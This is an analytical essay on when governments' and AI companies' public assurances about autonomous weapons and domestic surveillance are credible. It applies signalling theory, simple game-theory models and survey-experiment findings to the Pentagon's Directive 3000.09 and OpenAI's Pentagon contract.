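# When public assurances about military and surveillance AI use are credible

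## What is a public assurance, and why might anyone believe one?

A public assurance is a statement that the speaker will not use a technology in a certain way, or will prevent others from doing so. Governments and AI companies have given such assurances about weapons that pick their own targets and about domestic surveillance. Most of the tools for judging whether to believe an assurance come from international relations, where scholars have spent decades studying when one state should believe another's threats.

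Governments and companies both make public assurances about how AI will be used. In January 2023 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) reissued its policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires that these and less independent weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an addition to its contract with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under this term, the company's AI system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.

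A listener learns from the Pentagon's sentence that human judgment must have some place in the design, but not how much judgment or when. Many people think it says more. Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a requirement that US policy does not contain, for a "human in the loop" who approves each engagement.

OpenAI's sentence is firmer, but oddly, it assures the public about what OpenAI's customer, the Pentagon, will do. A listener therefore has to judge both the Pentagon's conduct and OpenAI's readiness to notice a violation and act on it. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if there were a violation.

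### Descriptions, intentions and promises

Many public assurances only describe what an organization is doing or plans to do, without promising anything. Transformer reported in *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* that when critics asked whether OpenAI's deal opened the way to mass surveillance, Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, replied that the Pentagon had not asked for help with bulk data on Americans. That describes present conduct, so nobody would have broken their word if the request arrived a month later. Barak added that the agreement did not permit such work, which is a claim about a promise. OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon "was not planning to use it for this purpose", but this is a second-hand statement of intention, and plans can change without anyone having lied. Only a promise can be broken, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts a promise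 as a commitment only if going back on it would be impossible or would leave the speaker much worse off.

Each kind of statement can contain escape wording, meaning terms that permit conduct the listener thinks the speaker has ruled out. A statement about what a customer has "asked" for doesn't cover what the customer does with a general-purpose tool without asking. OpenAI's report of the Pentagon's plans concerned "mass" domestic surveillance, so a programme that follows a few thousand people might fall outside it. The contract term contains the qualifier "intentionally", and Tech Policy Press asked in *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI’s deal with the Department of Defense* what that means for Americans whose records turn up incidentally in a large dataset.

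The Pentagon's term "appropriate" is similarly vague. It has no formal or agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), and in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left the term unexplained.

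None of this proves bad faith. "Intentionally" protects a sincere supplier from being called a liar over one stray record, and a flexible standard lets a ship's crew defend itself against a salvo of missiles without approving every interception by hand. But an insincere speaker would choose the same words for worse reasons, so readers can't tell from the wording alone whether an assurance is sincere.

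### Why the same words tell a listener so little

Game theorists call a speaker's hidden motives its "type." For an assurance, the most important part of the type is how much the speaker would gain from the AI use it promises to avoid. Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false, and that carries no penalty if broken. It is hard to believe when speakers of every type benefit from saying the same thing. Sterbenz and Trager's *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* describes this problem for threats. Every state gains if its opponent gives way, so even states with no will to fight have reason to sound determined. Assurances have the same problem, because a government would like its rivals to relax whether or not it means to keep a human in control of its weapons.

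A little arithmetic shows how much, or how little, a listener should move. Let *p* be the listener's estimate, before the speaker says anything, that the speaker is sincere. Suppose every sincere speaker gives the assurance and a share *q* of insincere ones give it too. After hearing it, the listener should put the chance of sincerity at

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

If a speaker is as likely to be sincere as not, and every insincere speaker would give the same assurance, *q* is 1 and the chance that the speaker is sincere stays at 50%. If only one in five insincere speakers would give it, the chance rises to about 83%, because fewer of them find the same words worthwhile to copy. A costly signal is a statement or act that insincere speakers would lose too much by copying.

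Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their standard example of cheap talk is private diplomatic assurances, but they acknowledge that officials who stress the same aims consistently over the years provide some, though noisy, evidence.

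They also point to a weakness in the theory. The usual models hold a speaker's type fixed, but real governments change their personnel, and the same people change their minds once a tempting option becomes available. A signal that would convince in the model can therefore fail in practice. Directive 3000.09 is a mild example. One administration issued the current text in 2023, and in June 2026 the next ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS recounts in *Defining Autonomy*. Listeners who had judged the sincerity of the first administration's officials had learned little about the second's.

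An assurance is also harder to check than a threat. A state that threatens war wants its rival to do something, and everyone can see whether the rival does it. If the rival refuses, the state must fight or back down in public. When a state keeps an assurance, nothing visible happens. A day on which no drone chooses a target by itself and no analyst runs a forbidden search looks the same as a day on which these things happen in secret. According to Just Security in July 2026, there were no known reports that US forces had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no known direct Pentagon statement that they had not. We would expect the same lack of information whether US forces had held back or had deployed the weapons and kept it secret.

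### Four ways of paying for belief

If words alone do so little to persuade a listener, the speaker has to back them with some cost. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways of doing so, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that these are only two of four kinds of cost, which differ in whether the speaker bears them now or later and whether they depend on what the speaker does afterwards.

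**Tying hands** means making a promise in a way that exposes whoever makes it to a penalty only if they later break it. A defence minister who tells parliament that a person will approve every strike may lose office if a leak shows that this was false. A laboratory that tells its customers that nobody will use its models to track citizens stands to lose those customers if someone does.

A **sunk cost** is one that the sender incurs when sending the signal and cannot recover, whatever it does later. A government that cancels a half-built autonomous weapon cannot recover the money it has spent. Similarly, a software company that turns down a contract to analyse citizens' location data permanently gives up the fee.

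An **installment cost** is one the sender will keep bearing in future, whatever it does. A state might agree to host and pay for foreign inspectors at its drone bases for ten years. On the surveillance side, OpenAI has come close to this by undertaking to keep security-cleared engineers on the Pentagon project and to run and update classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests). Quek warns that unless the sender truly cannot stop the installments, the listener has to wonder whether they will continue, so the sender may need to tie its hands about them as well.

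A **reducible cost** is one the sender bears at the start and recovers if it acts as it said. Patell and Guest give the example of escrow, in which a state hands assets to a third party, gets them back if it honours its commitment to restraint, and forfeits them otherwise. Similarly, a supplier of surveillance software could lodge a smaller bond that an auditor returns after clean inspections.

Real signals usually combine these mechanisms. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, maintaining it is an installment cost, and any public pledge attached to it also ties the signaler's hands.

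Quek wrote about threats, and his scheme needs some changes to apply to assurances. His standard example of a reducible cost is a programme of bomb shelters, which makes a threat to fight more believable because the government gets value from the shelters if war comes. For an assurance, the government has to recover the cost by *not* acting, and Patell and Guest concede that governments have almost no experience with such devices.

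Sunk costs can also fail to distinguish honest assurances from dishonest ones. In a crisis, the state that cares most about the prize will accept the largest costs to look resolved, so the costs it accepts show how much it cares. With an assurance, a dishonest speaker can have the stronger incentive. Patell and Guest imagine a United States with so large a lead in AI that it could overpower any rival. A government that secretly meant to exploit the lead would gain even more from keeping its rivals calm than an honest one would. It would accept any sunk or installment cost an honest government would, and then exploit the lead anyway. Their case is extreme, and the argument weakens where sincere speakers have more to gain from trust. For example, a company that hopes to keep customers who care about privacy for many years can accept a larger sacrifice than a dishonest competitor that expects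 to be exposed within months.

Quek also tested whether people respond to the four kinds of cost as the theory predicts. In December 2017 he told 1,707 American adults that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Each respondent read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

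| Kind of cost | When paid | Depends on later conduct? | Average rating, no cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small sacrifice raised belief only in the experiment on reducible costs. In the other three, ratings fell slightly, though by no more than chance could explain. Fearon had guessed that a small sacrifice might not help, because a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a full one. For installment costs, even the difference between no cost and high cost was too small to rule out chance, and Quek suspects that people discount future payments.

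The first column of ratings is a reason for caution. All four groups read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap can only come from how Quek described the cost, and it is larger than the full effect of a high cost in three of the experiments. Reducible costs appear to have a large effect partly because their ratings started lowest, and at the high cost their rating was level with that of tied hands. Respondents were also judging a threat between two imaginary countries, and they might not treat a promise of restraint the same way.

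Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought Quek's scheme to AI policy in October 2023 with *Decoding Intentions*, a brief published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. The brief gives AI examples of each kind of cost. Public policy statements and votes in international bodies tie hands. Licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Ongoing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the chips in data centres, are paid for in installments. Spending on models whose workings people can interpret is a cost that a developer may earn back. The brief then applies the scheme to military AI, to American signalling about "democratic AI" (AI that respects rights and privacy), and to companies' decisions about releasing language models.

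The brief made the theory usable for people who write AI policy, but it defines a costly signal too loosely, as one whose sender loses something after backing down. That definition fits tied hands and forfeited escrow, but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its word. The brief also classes unilateral policy statements as tying hands, without further conditions. Even a solemn statement is cheap talk unless some audience would notice a breach and penalize the speaker for it.

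### Who speaks, and who listens

An audience cost is what a speaker loses with voters, allies, rivals, staff, customers or investors when they see it break its word. The size of this loss depends heavily on who is speaking.

A state can give assurances on behalf of all its organs, but a single agency can give them only for itself. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that Directive 3000.09 covers the Pentagon but not border control, the police or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Among companies, laboratories train the general models, while suppliers build finished weapons or data systems, sometimes using those models. Anduril, an American drone maker, is a supplier. Its chief executive was describing present conduct in 2023 when he said that an operator still makes the final decision to strike with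 the firm's Altius drone. According to Just Security, though, the drone can carry out the whole mission alone.

Governments answer to voters and legislators at home and to allies and rivals abroad. A week after the White House ordered the directive updated, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect soldiers and allies if the new text weakened testing or human judgment. Such a letter has little effect on a department by itself, but it puts on record that someone who votes on its budget is watching. Courts differ from these audiences because they can order a remedy, but only when the assurance has some legal form.

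A company's nearest audiences are its staff, customers and investors, and they can act quickly. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, employees questioned it in public and some users cancelled their accounts and switched to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Within days OpenAI had added the surveillance clause. But these people were reacting to terms they could read, and they would not be able to react to a secret breach two years later.

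The brief warns that companies may weigh such costs differently from governments, and audiences can want different things from the same promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. A pledge made in front of voters at home may therefore do little to reassure the rival it was meant for.

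## How costly must a broken promise be?

A penalty for breaking an assurance protects the listener only if it outweighs what the speaker stands to gain from breaking it. A speaker who might get away with a breach will give the penalty less weight. A small model with four quantities shows how large the penalty has to be.

*V* is the speaker's gain when listeners fully believe the assurance. For a government, that might be a rival that slows its own weapons programme, and for a company, customers who stay. *B* is the speaker's gain from the forbidden use. *C* is the audience cost, which the speaker pays only if someone catches it breaking its word. The letter *q*, which stood earlier for the share of insincere speakers who copy an assurance, now stands for the detection probability, the chance that a breach becomes known to someone able to punish it. A speaker that breaks its word therefore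 expects to lose *qC* on average. It has three options:

- promise and keep the promise, for a payoff of *V*
- promise and break the promise, for *V* + *B* − *qC*
- make no promise and go ahead with the use, for *B*

Once a speaker has promised, it gains from breaking the promise if *B* is greater than *qC*. *V* doesn't affect this choice, because the speaker benefits from being believed either way. Before promising, a speaker that intends to break its word compares *V* + *B* − *qC* with *B* alone, so it gains from the false promise only if *V* is greater than *qC*. *B* cancels out because the speaker could have had the forbidden use without promising, so the only benefit the lie adds is being believed.

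If *qC* is at least *V*, nobody profits from a promise they mean to break. Assuming that speakers don't lie when they would gain nothing by it, those with *B* below *V* promise and keep their word, the others stay silent, and every promise holds. If *qC* is below *V*, opportunists promise too, and they break their word whenever *B* exceeds *qC*.

The expected penalty can therefore deter false promises even if it is smaller than an opportunist's gain from the forbidden use. It only has to exceed what the listener's trust is worth to the opportunist.

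### A worked example

Let *V* be 10 and *C* be 40, in arbitrary units. A restrained speaker has a *B* of 3 and an opportunist has a *B* of 30, and the listener initially thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose also that the value of being believed falls in proportion to the listener's doubt, so a promise that the listener gives an even chance of being kept is worth 5 to the speaker instead of 10.

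| Detection probability | Speaker | Promise and keep | Promise and break | No promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (belief worth 5) | Restrained | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| 0.1 (belief worth 5) | Opportunist | 5 | **31** | 30 |
| 0.5 (belief worth 10) | Restrained | **10** | −7 | 3 |
| 0.5 (belief worth 10) | Opportunist | 10 | 20 | **30** |

At a detection probability of 0.1, the expected penalty is only 4. Both speakers promise, so the listener learns nothing from the promise, and the opportunist breaks its promise. At 0.5, the expected penalty is 20. The opportunist would still break a promise if it made one, but it does better by staying silent. Only the restrained speaker promises, so the listener can fully believe the promise.

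The change between these cases is gradual. At *q* = 0.2, the expected penalty is 8. If every opportunist promised, being believed would be worth 5, and an opportunist would lose by lying. If none did, being believed would be worth 10, and an opportunist would gain by lying. In equilibrium, a quarter of opportunists promise, which leaves the listener 80% confident and makes being believed worth exactly 8. From *q* = 0.25 upwards, no opportunist promises. Below 0.075, even the restrained speaker would break its word, and an assurance would be worth nothing.

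Deterrence depends only on *qC*, the probability of exposure times the resulting loss. A scandal that would cost a company 40 but has a one in ten chance of breaking therefore deters it no more than a certain fine of 4. If customers would leave over a secret surveillance programme but have almost no way of learning about it, the company's promise not to run one gives them little assurance.

### Temptations that grow after the promise

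The result that speakers keep every promise depends on *B* not changing. At *q* = 0.5, only the restrained speaker promises. Its *B* could rise from 3 to 25 after it promises, perhaps because a war breaks out or a new model makes a forbidden kind of surveillance far more useful. Keeping the promise would still yield 10, but breaking it would yield 10 + 25 − 20 = 15, so the speaker would break it. The listener was still right to believe the promise, since a speaker whose *B* was 25 at the outset would have kept quiet. For the speaker to keep its promise after the rise, the expected penalty would have to reach 25, which at the same *C* requires a detection probability of 0.625.

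An assurance therefore has to last, as well as be honest when the speaker gives it. For it to be honest at that point, the expected penalty for breaking it must match *V*. For it to last, the penalty must also match the largest *B* that the speaker or its successor is likely to face.

Patell and Guest call a change in the speaker's wishes the type shift problem, and they calculate how much of this risk a rival will tolerate before attacking. In their model, a restrained state has some chance of turning aggressive before it gains a decisive lead in AI. Its rival refrains from attacking first only if that chance is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from subjugation. If subjugation would be five times as bad as war, a chance above 20% is enough to provoke an attack, even if the original promise was sincere. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect the state to become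 more aggressive as it nears dominance.

A speaker may break a promise because it has grown more powerful, even if its wishes haven't changed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose the restrained speaker's *B* stays at 3, but *C* falls from 40 to 5 because others can now hardly hurt it. At *q* = 0.5, the expected penalty is 2.5, which is less than *B*, so the speaker breaks its word. Patell and Guest think powerful AI could put the United States in this position. Sums that look huge today might seem trivial after rapid economic growth, and a dominant state would have less reason to care whether other states trusted it.

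The scenario is speculative, but smaller versions of both problems are easy to imagine. A war makes an autonomous weapon more valuable to a government that renounced it in peacetime. A supplier whose customers depend on its software loses less by disappointing them than it would have as a newcomer.

### Why a sacrifice proves so little

A speaker that faces a weak penalty might try to show its restraint with a sunk cost, *S*, which it incurs when it makes the promise and never recovers. If *q* is again 0.1 and this sacrifice convinces the listener, the restrained speaker ends up with 10 − *S*, compared with 3 for silence, so it will accept a sacrifice of at most 7. An opportunist that copies the sacrifice ends up with 10 + 30 − 4 − *S*, compared with 30 for silence, so it gains from copying only if *S* is below 6. A sacrifice above 6 and no greater than 7 therefore separates the two.

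That range is narrow, and it exists only because there is some penalty for a breach. The restrained speaker will sacrifice up to *V* minus its own *B*, while the opportunist will sacrifice up to *V* minus *qC*. Without any penalty, the opportunist would sacrifice up to 10 and could match any sacrifice the restrained speaker was willing to make. The restrained speaker may not want to make a sacrifice in this range, since giving up 6.5 leaves it with 3.5, which is less than the 5 it gets by promising without a sacrifice and being only half believed.

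The window closes altogether if being believed is worth 15 to the opportunist and still 10 to the restrained speaker. The opportunist will then copy any sacrifice below 11, but the restrained speaker still won't make one above 7, so no sacrifice the restrained speaker is willing to make can distinguish the two.

Patell and Guest use the same arithmetic to argue that an aggressive government would copy any sunk or installment cost a restrained one would accept. In their game, a state that is either restrained or aggressive sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival holds back, the first state gains its lead and chooses whether to exploit it. A restrained state will sacrifice up to what it would lose in the war it hopes to avoid. An aggressive state will sacrifice up to that amount plus everything it expects to gain from domination.

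Tied hands can still work in Patell and Guest's game, but differently than in the small model. In the small model, an opportunist that makes no promise goes on collecting *B*. In their game, staying silent leads to war, so the aggressive state always promises. It keeps its word only if the penalty is at least as large as its whole gain from domination. With the numbers above, an opportunist that had to promise would keep its word only if the expected penalty were at least 30. The rival can't tell from a pledge backed by such a penalty which kind of state it faces, but both kinds have a reason to keep it.

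Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs are anywhere near that large. They also stress that they start with the hardest case, in which the rival is sure the lead is coming. Real rivals would be unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether the United States would use the lead to destroy them. A modest gain in confidence might then be enough to prevent a war, and it might need to last only until the rival caught up.

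They also consider removing *B* instead of raising the penalty. A "foreclosure guarantee" makes the forbidden act impossible or extremely difficult, for example because a country's AI systems lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them no matter who asks. If it worked, rivals would no longer need to guess at anyone's motives. But developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need to know that no undisclosed system existed. A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without those limits.

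### What Fearon showed about threats

The theory behind these comparisons began with threats of war. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which two leaders choose at each moment to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Because staying in becomes more dangerous for a leader who doesn't mean to fight, each side can learn about the other's real preferences from its persistence.

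Fearon's later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), compared tied hands with sunk costs. In the game, as Quek's supplement describes it, a defender and a challenger each privately know how much they value a disputed prize. The defender chooses the size of its signal, the challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then decides whether to fight. Fearon's two main results were that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and that they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

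Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* why bluffing fails. A defender that truly means to fight can set the penalty for backing down as high as possible, because it will never suffer that penalty. A bluffer would have to set the same penalty and risk suffering all of it. Such a high penalty also raises the risk of war, since a leader who faces it may have to fight over something he would otherwise have conceded.

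The ranking of assurances is the same in the small model. With a detection probability of 0.5, the restrained speaker keeps the full 10. If the probability is 0.1 and the speaker has to prove its restraint through sacrifice, it keeps less than 4.

The no-bluffing result is less robust. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic against bluffing did not seem to operate in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered one reason, which is that bluffing becomes possible again when a single act both costs money whatever happens and ties the leader's hands. Mobilizing an army does both, because it has to be paid for even if there is no war and it ties the leader's hands by improving the odds of victory.

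### Why reassurance may be harder

Scholars disagree about whether the logic carries over from threats to assurances. Andrew Kydd was optimistic in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In the usual model of reassurance, one kind of state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner that trusts it, another kind prefers exploitation, and a state can't tell which kind it is facing. Kydd held, as Yoder quotes him, that signals that separate the two kinds "will always be available". States can start with something small, such as a trade treaty, and move on to a security treaty once the first has built some trust. If reassurance fails, Kydd thought, the natural conclusion is that at least one side had hostile aims after all. Offensive realists, by contrast, hold that states have to assume the worst about one another, as Yoder and Haynes describe the debate in *Signaling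 under the Security Dilemma*.

Yoder takes a position between them, arguing that reassurance is possible but systematically harder than making a threat believable. One reason is that honest reassurance usually leaves the speaker worse off. A state that means to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on fighting, but a peaceful state that disarms to calm one rival exposes itself to all the others. Kydd had suggested that leaders could commit themselves by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but Yoder replies that this would also constrain them against hostile third parties. A promise to forgo autonomous weapons has the same drawback, because the government would lack them against every enemy, including those that had promised nothing.

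Growing power also makes a state's threats more credible and its gentle behavior less reassuring. A rising state that threatens to fight today will be even more willing to fight when it is stronger, so its rivals can take the threat seriously. But if it behaves gently today, it may only be waiting until it is stronger. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate with the United States and keep growing.

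Motives are also harder to read when a state gives assurances than when it makes demands. A state making demands wants its opponent to know which issue it cares about most. Yoder notes that in the 1960s the United States acknowledged it would give way over Czechoslovakia, which made its stand over Berlin more believable. A state caught misbehaving after giving assurances has reason to hide its priorities, and will claim a motive that its listener finds harmless. An agency that had promised not to monitor citizens could likewise say that it searched their records only to find foreign spies.

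Even tying hands may be difficult for the long promises that matter most here. Fearon thought it worked best in short crises, because a public commitment is tied to the leader who makes it, and leaders change. He suggested that sunk costs might be the only feasible signal over decades. If Patell and Guest are right that sunk costs reveal little about restraint, a lasting assurance needs a penalty that falls on whoever holds the office.

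Models of reassurance normally assume that the speaker knows what the listener would regard as cooperative. Haynes and Yoder (2020) dropped that assumption in *Offsetting Uncertainty* and found that honest signalling became easier, plausibly because a speaker who doesn't know what the listener wants to hear can't tailor a lie to it. This helps little with AI assurances. Campaigners, legislators and customers have said in detail which promises about weapons and surveillance they want, so an insincere speaker knows what to say.

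### When the penalty has a ceiling

In Fearon's model, leaders can create audience costs as large as they like. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that can create them only up to a maximum, which many scholars think is the usual situation. The defender is either willing or unwilling to fight over a prize.

If the maximum audience cost is high enough, tying hands remains the best strategy. How high it must be depends on how much a bluff would achieve. In one numerical example, the certainty of a fight would deter two challengers in five, and an audience cost of 0.53 is enough. In another, it would deter two in three, and the necessary cost rises to 1.02, which is more than the prize is worth to the unwilling defender (0.8 in both examples). Below the necessary level, some unwilling defenders bluff, and at still lower levels all of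 them do. War also becomes more likely than with sunk costs, because challengers sometimes test a defender they suspect of bluffing and find that it was willing to fight.

A somewhat larger penalty can leave the defender worse off on average. When every unwilling defender bluffs anyway, a higher audience cost adds no information and only increases the penalty for backing down. The same happens in the small model. As the expected penalty rises from 3 to 5, the average payoff of the two speakers falls from 18.5 to 17.5, because the opportunist keeps lying and faces a larger penalty. Opportunists start to drop out only when the penalty exceeds 5, and the average returns to 20 when it reaches 10. A speaker that can create only weak penalties may therefore have little reason to strengthen them slightly, even though its listeners would benefit from a much stronger one.

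Sawada and colleagues propose an alternative for such speakers. The defender commits to a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule specifies which costly action it will take in each case. The defender stays free to fight or concede, but gives up control over what it reveals. Because the rule prevents imitation, the action doesn't have to be costly enough to deter it, and the least costly visible action is enough. The rule should assign that action to whichever kind of defender is rarer. If most defenders are willing to fight, the unwilling one takes the costly action, and taking no action becomes a sign of resolve.

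Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could supply the commitment. They cite as a partial precedent the American system of military alert levels, which links each level of threat to prearranged steps. For an assurance, the equivalent might be a law requiring an agency to publish a notice whenever it begins a use it had renounced. The absence of a notice would then be evidence that the agency was keeping its promise. But this works only if the agency can't evade the rule once it has something to hide, and they leave such imperfect commitment to later research.

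### What the model leaves out

No one has measured *V*, *B* or *C* for a real assurance, so the numbers are useful for seeing which comparisons matter but not for predicting what a particular government will do. *C* is especially doubtful because the model has a single audience that always punishes a breach, whereas real audiences may disagree, forget or approve. Survey experiments give a first idea of how often they punish.

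Speakers also influence the penalty they face. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues from the record of the Cold War that states avoid binding commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and make flexible ones instead. A government that fears having to fight without a weapon its enemy uses has a similar reason to keep its assurances loose. Escape wording lets it loosen an assurance without visibly retreating from it. If people can't agree whether a search was "intentional", the speaker may face no penalty even when everyone knows what it did.

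In the model, a promise is either kept or broken. A real speaker can also withdraw it openly before acting against it. Withdrawing a promise may hurt the speaker far less than breaking it, so a restrained speaker whose *B* has risen to 25 might announce a new policy instead. Listeners would get a warning but lose the protection they had counted on.

The calculation also leaves out mistakes. An honest speaker may have a careless employee, or an auditor may accuse it wrongly. With *C* at 40, a 10% chance of undeserved punishment reduces the restrained speaker's payoff from 10 to 6. If the chance is above 17.5%, the speaker would do better to promise nothing. A harsh penalty combined with poor detection can therefore deter promises from the speakers a listener would most like to hear from.

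Finally, the model assumes that the same speaker gets the benefit, *B*, and bears the penalty, *C*. When OpenAI assures the public about what the Pentagon will do, most of *B* goes to the Pentagon, while much of *C* falls on OpenAI. Angry customers can give OpenAI a reason to watch the Pentagon closely, but they do little to deter the Pentagon. OpenAI could pass some of the penalty on to the Pentagon by ending the contract, provided the Pentagon couldn't easily buy a similar system from someone else.

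## Do audiences punish broken assurances?

Most of what researchers know about the size of audience costs comes from survey experiments. A researcher writes two versions of a story about a leader, identical except that the leader breaks a promise in one, and randomly assigns each participant to read one version. Any large difference in approval between the two groups must come from the broken promise. Real crises seldom allow this comparison because they differ in many ways besides what the leader said beforehand.

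The first direct evidence concerned threats. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) compared public approval of a hypothetical president who stayed out of a foreign conflict with approval of one who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active citizens. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

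This result has held up well. In early 2023 researchers ran a version of the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. Backing down lowered approval in all seven countries, though on average by only about half as much as in the earlier American research.

A leader who gives an assurance promises not to act, and breaks it by acting. People may judge that differently, especially if they think the action was right.

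### Promises to stay out of a war

In his inaugural address of March 1861, Abraham Lincoln said there would be no invasion of the southern states. In late April he still denied any intention of invading Virginia, but added "as I understand the word invasion". At the end of June he called two councils of war to authorize an attack on southern forces at Manassas, Virginia.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) uses this episode to point out a gap in the theory. Scholars had written almost entirely about leaders who threaten force and then fail to use it. If the public dislikes inconsistency itself, it should also punish a leader who promises not to fight and then fights.

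To test this, they recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and told them that one country had invaded another. In the scenario, the president either threatened to send troops if the attack continued or said the United States would stay out. The president later either sent troops or did not. Some respondents whose president changed course also read that new information had prompted the change and that military experts agreed with it. The table gives the share of each group that approved of how the president handled the situation.

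| Outcome | President kept to the first statement | President reversed it | President reversed it, citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No troops sent | 51% | 29% (empty threat) | 65% |
| Troops sent | 53% | 41% (broken promise to stay out) | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out, a little over half the penalty for an empty threat. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 19 points. New information reduced the penalty to 2 points, a gap that could easily be chance. This gives a government an easy excuse for dropping a limit on its weapons, because it can nearly always say that the enemy has changed and that its experts agree, and it can classify the evidence.

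Levy and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller penalty. People may come up with a justification themselves. Respondents who read no explanation were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had new information when he sent troops after promising to stay out than when he failed to carry out a threat. They may also have understood the promise to mean only that the United States would stay out for the time being. The president in the story had merely "said" that the country would stay out, which is closer to a statement of intention than to a firm promise. Breaking a more explicit pledge might have brought a larger penalty, but Levy and colleagues left that question for future research.

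Later experiments disagree about whether the penalty exists. Quek found in 2017 that the public punished a leader who violated a commitment to peace. Takei and Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in July and August 2021 and reported the results in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). An empty threat still lowered approval, but a president who sent troops after promising to stay out received no less support than one who had been consistent. Takei and Paolino suggest that scholars have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that the penalty for it depends on the period and the setting.

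Under either explanation, a government deciding whether to break an assurance would probably conclude that it has good reason to hope it will escape punishment but can't count on it. The evidence that voters punish empty threats is far stronger than the evidence that they punish broken assurances, so a listener shouldn't assume that an assurance to voters constrains a leader as much as a threat does.

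### What a breach costs abroad

A state that breaks an assurance may also lose credibility with foreigners. An experiment in May 2024 measured this loss among 1,515 American adults. They read about tension between China and Japan over disputed islands and Taiwan, and then read that in the 2030s one of the two countries, chosen at random, announced a massive military build-up. A random half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment (to a peaceful rise for China, or to military restraint for Japan). All participants then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

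Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share of respondents who thought they would probably believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, though Japan's drop was just within the range of chance. The gap between the two countries was too large to be put down to chance.

So these Americans punished an ally less than a rival for the same conduct, perhaps partly because people blame a rival's misconduct on its character and a friend's on its circumstances. In 2013, Lyall, Blair and Imai found something similar in Afghanistan, where violence by the foreign coalition reduced support for it, but Taliban violence barely affected attitudes towards the Taliban. They called this the "home team discount". Americans may also have thought a stronger Japan would be useful to them.

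The 2024 experiment found weaker effects on four other measures: support for the country's change of policy, willingness to work with its government, trust in its government and trust in its citizens. Across the two countries, only three of the eight comparisons showed a penalty larger than chance would explain. China did no worse than Japan on any of the four measures. Willingness to work with the government did not clearly fall for either country, even though respondents had less faith in China's word.

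If people elsewhere react as these Americans did, allies would be inclined to forgive a broken assurance, even though they have the most cooperation to withdraw. Rivals would be quick to conclude that the government that gave it is a liar, but they trusted that government little to begin with and might keep dealing with it anyway. The United States could therefore abandon a pledge on autonomous weapons and lose credibility mainly with China and Russia, while its alliances stayed much the same.

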